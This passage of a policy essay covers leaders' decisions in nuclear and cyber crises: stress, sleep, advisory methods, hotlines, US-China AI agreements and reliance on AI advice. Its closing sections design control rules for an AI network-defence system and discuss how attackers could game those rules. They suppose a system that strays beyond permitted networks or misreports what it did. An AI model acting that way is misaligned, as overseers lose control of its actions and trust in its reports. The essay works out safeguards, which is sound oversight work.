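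Police studies suggest that some skills are easier to protect from stress than others. In a 2011 Dutch experiment with 27 officers, those who had practised against opponents who fired back could then shoot as accurately under threat as without it, and still could four months later. But in the Dutch study of mistaken shootings, three weeks of training did not reduce the effect of threat on officers' decisions. The evidence that training protects judgement, which a president needs more help with than aim, is therefore weaker.

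George recommended rehearsals for top policymakers because each new administration has to manage its first crisis well without experience of the last one. Rehearsals take time that leaders are reluctant to give, and leaders may learn habits from the scenario that don't suit the next crisis.

The evidence for rest is stronger. In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges combined 70 articles on short-term sleep loss and found that it greatly increased lapses of attention (by 0.78 standard deviations), while its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small (0.13) and could have been due to chance. The reasoning result may not apply to leaders in a crisis, because reasoning tests usually supply all the facts at the start. In a 1999 experiment by Yvonne Harrison and James Horne, ten people who went without sleep for 36 hours could still analyse a written argument, but they did badly at a business game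 in which the situation kept changing, because they stuck to tactics that no longer worked.

Tired people are also poor judges of how tired they are. A 2003 study led by Hans Van Dongen found that two weeks of six hours or less in bed each night could impair people as much as one or two nights without sleep, though they were largely unaware of it. An official who feels fine in the second week of a crisis should still go home on schedule. George wanted leaders' doctors to watch for fatigue and advise on sleeping pills and stimulants.

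Rotating staff has a drawback too, because the new shift may not know what the old one learned. Hospitals face the same problem every day. When nine of them taught doctors a standard way to hand over patients, medical errors fell by 23 per cent. The study compared the periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. Most officials can rotate with a deputy, but the president cannot easily hand over to anyone.

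### Getting more options in front of a leader

George's best-known proposal, multiple advocacy, was for advisers with different views to argue their cases in front of a president, while an official with no policy of his own to promote makes sure that each gets a fair hearing. If the defence ministry has forty analysts and the foreign ministry has four, for example, the official finds the diplomats more help. The system takes time, as George recognised, so it suits a ten-day crisis much better than a ten-minute one.

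The advisory process also has to suit the leader. George contrasted Franklin Roosevelt's freewheeling style with Richard Nixon's orderly one, and doubted that a single set of rules could work for both. He also warned that a leader who fears depending on advisers may overcompensate and lose the benefit of good ones. Rivalry between departments can bring out interests that a small, frightened group has overlooked, but it can also turn into a fight over jurisdiction.

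A less demanding method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan. George was sceptical of this, partly because of Vietnam. James Thomson, a former official, described how Lyndon Johnson's advisers treated George Ball, who sincerely opposed escalation, as the in-house devil's advocate. They listened to him politely, felt that they had heard the other side, and carried on.

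Experiments largely support George. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play the part. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more and better solutions, even when they knew that the devil's advocate really held the view. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that among business employees and managers, real disagreement reduced a group's preference for supporting information more than a devil's advocate did. Assigned dissent still seems better than none. A president should invite the regional specialist who already thinks the plan is wrong, and appoint a devil's advocate only if everybody agrees with the plan. The specialist may be mistaken, and each extra person makes a leak more likely.

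Checklists help with the simpler problem of forgetting a step that everyone knows is necessary. In a 2013 trial, 17 operating-theatre teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest. They missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with a checklist and 23 per cent when they worked from memory. Doctors know these steps in advance. Nobody could write an equivalent list for a confrontation over Taiwan, but officials could use a short one to check whether two reports come from the same source and to consider what would happen if the government waited an hour. The first check might have helped in the White House shelter on 11 September 2001.

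### Making the window longer

Forces that can survive an attack give a leader time because she doesn't have to use them before the enemy's missiles land. A president who would otherwise have 13 minutes to decide would have nearly 24 hours if her submarines could retaliate a day later.

Missile submarines give a leader time to deliberate only if she or a successor survives and can reach them, so the command system has to survive as well. She also has to be willing to wait, and the United States still keeps the option of launching on warning even though it has had missile submarines since 1960. Submarines are also expensive, with twelve new American ones expected to cost more than $100 billion, and AI that could track them would make them more vulnerable to attack.

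Direct communication links can keep a misunderstanding from using up the time leaders have to decide. In October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles over the radio partly to save time. The two countries set up a direct teletype link the next year. During the war of June 1967, Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, and not to join the fighting. We can't know what Soviet commanders would have done without the message, but it explained ambiguous flights that could have alarmed them.

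A communication link helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Forged messages are a newer problem. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fake audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis. Officials will have to authenticate what they receive, which takes time.

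After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. In late 2026, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

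Officers from both sides discussed further channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But in mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements within the American administration were slowing progress on the memorandum. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking. The 2023 balloon incident supports this argument, since the two capitals had a line but no habit of using it.

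An agreed pause goes further than a link, because both sides suspend some action for a fixed time. On 28 July 1914 the Kaiser suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and halt there while the powers negotiated, and Grey soon proposed much the same. Austria-Hungary did not agree. A pause would have served Britain and perhaps Germany, but Austria-Hungary wanted to defeat Serbia and had little to gain from stopping.

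Pauses can also speed up the events they are meant to slow. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. The rule closed the markets early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the halt. Commanders who expect a ceasefire may similarly attack shortly before it begins.

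### Limits on AI in nuclear decisions

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, and Shanahan wrote in 2025 that it was not yet clear whether later administrations would follow up on it.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would surely cover a nuclear launch, but his account does not mention nuclear weapons or the 2024 statement, so it is not evidence that the two governments reaffirmed that statement. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that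 neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". The Israeli officer who reportedly approved targets after 20 seconds each was involved in every one.

Earlier commitments also have gaps. According to Shanahan, a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the published version omits nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment at the United Nations in 2022 without mentioning AI. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) proposes extending the Biden-Xi statement to all nuclear-armed states, or having each make its own declaration if they can't agree on a joint one.

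This would take little effort and is probably worth doing, but it wouldn't address the more likely problem of software that shapes what the leader believes before she decides. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it very hard to establish what software another country's analysts use. A government could adopt Shanahan's proposal alone. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so a president would at least know which paragraphs to ask about. He also wants them to trace how AI in ordinary military systems could affect those assessments.

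### Slowing the acceptance of AI advice

People under time pressure accept fewer bad recommendations from an AI if they are asked for their own answer before they see its advice, as the experiments with imaginary alien patients found. Asking first can also make them reject good advice.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people stop and think in a 2021 experiment with 199 participants. One of the others made people wait before the advice appeared, and the other showed it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. However, participants disliked the designs that helped them most. An officer who finds a prompt annoying and usually unnecessary will soon learn to click through it.

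*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a similar 2026 exercise with groups. In a workshop, military advisers, behavioural scientists and others went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round was conventional, the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third also had AI-based warnings. The warnings appeared before each group's discussion and flagged points where bias might enter, but made no recommendations.

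The participants tended to trust AI when it supported what they already thought and to dismiss it when it didn't. If they treat warnings the same way, the people who most need a warning will ignore it. The exercise can't show how well the warnings worked, because every group saw them only after two rounds of practice with the same crisis.

When a system shows how uncertain each recommendation is, people can focus their checks on the doubtful ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes five hours. Checking only the 20 with the lowest confidence ratings takes one hour, which is a good use of time if those 20 include 7 of the 10 errors. The other three errors become more dangerous than before, because their higher confidence ratings give people less reason to question them.

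In a 2025 experiment, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate language models were, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. Wording that matched the model's level of confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy. In another 2025 experiment, with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Neither experiment was designed to test people in a crisis, and someone with thirty seconds to decide may not open a source.

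A confidence score is helpful only if a system is right about nine times in ten when it gives a score of 90 per cent. Messmer points out that little data from nuclear crises exists to train a system on, and that peacetime data may look quite different. This shortage also makes the scores hard to check. An old record can also lead a system to give a wrong answer with a high score, as the one at Minab could have done, so the date of the latest photograph may be more useful to a reviewer than the score.

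### Settling the question of trust in peacetime

A government can decide much of this before a crisis. Shanahan wants detailed studies of AI's influence on nuclear decisions to begin now. In the case of the president whose networks are under attack, the government would decide beforehand which tests an AI system must pass, what it may then do, and when to switch it off.

The tests should determine the conditions of approval. If a system carries out 3,000 trial actions without a single forbidden one, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about one in 1,000, provided it behaves the same way in use. Defending the networks might take 5,000 actions in a night, so even a system that passed could average up to about five forbidden acts that night. That may be tolerable if the worst it can do is disconnect a printer, but not if it can shut down a hospital. Officials could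 therefore approve the system to isolate infected computers, which staff can reconnect, and require a person's consent before it deletes anything.

A withdrawal rule might require staff to disconnect the system if it accesses a network outside a stated list or misreports what it did. Such a rule is easier to agree on before a crisis than during an attack in which the system is the only thing keeping the hackers out. The approval should also lapse when the developer replaces the model. All of this costs money every year, mostly for crises that never happen, and allowing only tested versions will sometimes leave the government with an older system than its attackers have.

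### When the rules don't fit

Rules written in peacetime can fail, as the mobilisation plans of 1914 did, because their writers imagined a different crisis. Suppose officials approved the system for the ministries' networks, but the hackers attack the computers that run the power grid, where nobody has tested it. If staff follow the rule mechanically, they may refuse help that would have worked. If the president sets the rule aside, she must again decide by evening on very little evidence, and the system's certificate may make her overconfident.

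Several workshop participants showed how that confidence arises. Before the simulation introduced any uncertainty, they took comfort in the safeguards around nuclear weapons and in the thought that somebody had modelled such a crisis before.

An override can deal with some unforeseen cases. For example, two officials from different departments might extend the approval to named computers for twelve hours. The extension would then lapse unless they renewed it. This limits the scope and duration of a hasty exception, but a frightened government may keep renewing it without reconsidering it.

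Opponents can also exploit the rules. Suppose the government requires a six-hour review before any AI system takes control of its networks. Hackers who know this and need four hours to wreck the grid can be sure of finishing before the review ends. Officials could instead draw the length of each review at random from between one and eleven hours, keeping the average at six. The four-hour attack would then finish first only 70 per cent of the time. But a seven-hour attack, which could never finish before a six-hour review, would now finish first 40 per cent of the time, and some reviews would be too short to find anything.

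It is probably better to limit the delay to actions that can't be undone. The system could then start isolating computers at once, while its wider powers were still under review. The hackers might then try to exploit the withdrawal rule. If they can forge a log entry that makes the system appear to have left its permitted networks, staff will switch off the government's own defence. Staff could guard against this by checking a second log that the hackers can't reach, but a system that really has broken the rules would keep running while they check.
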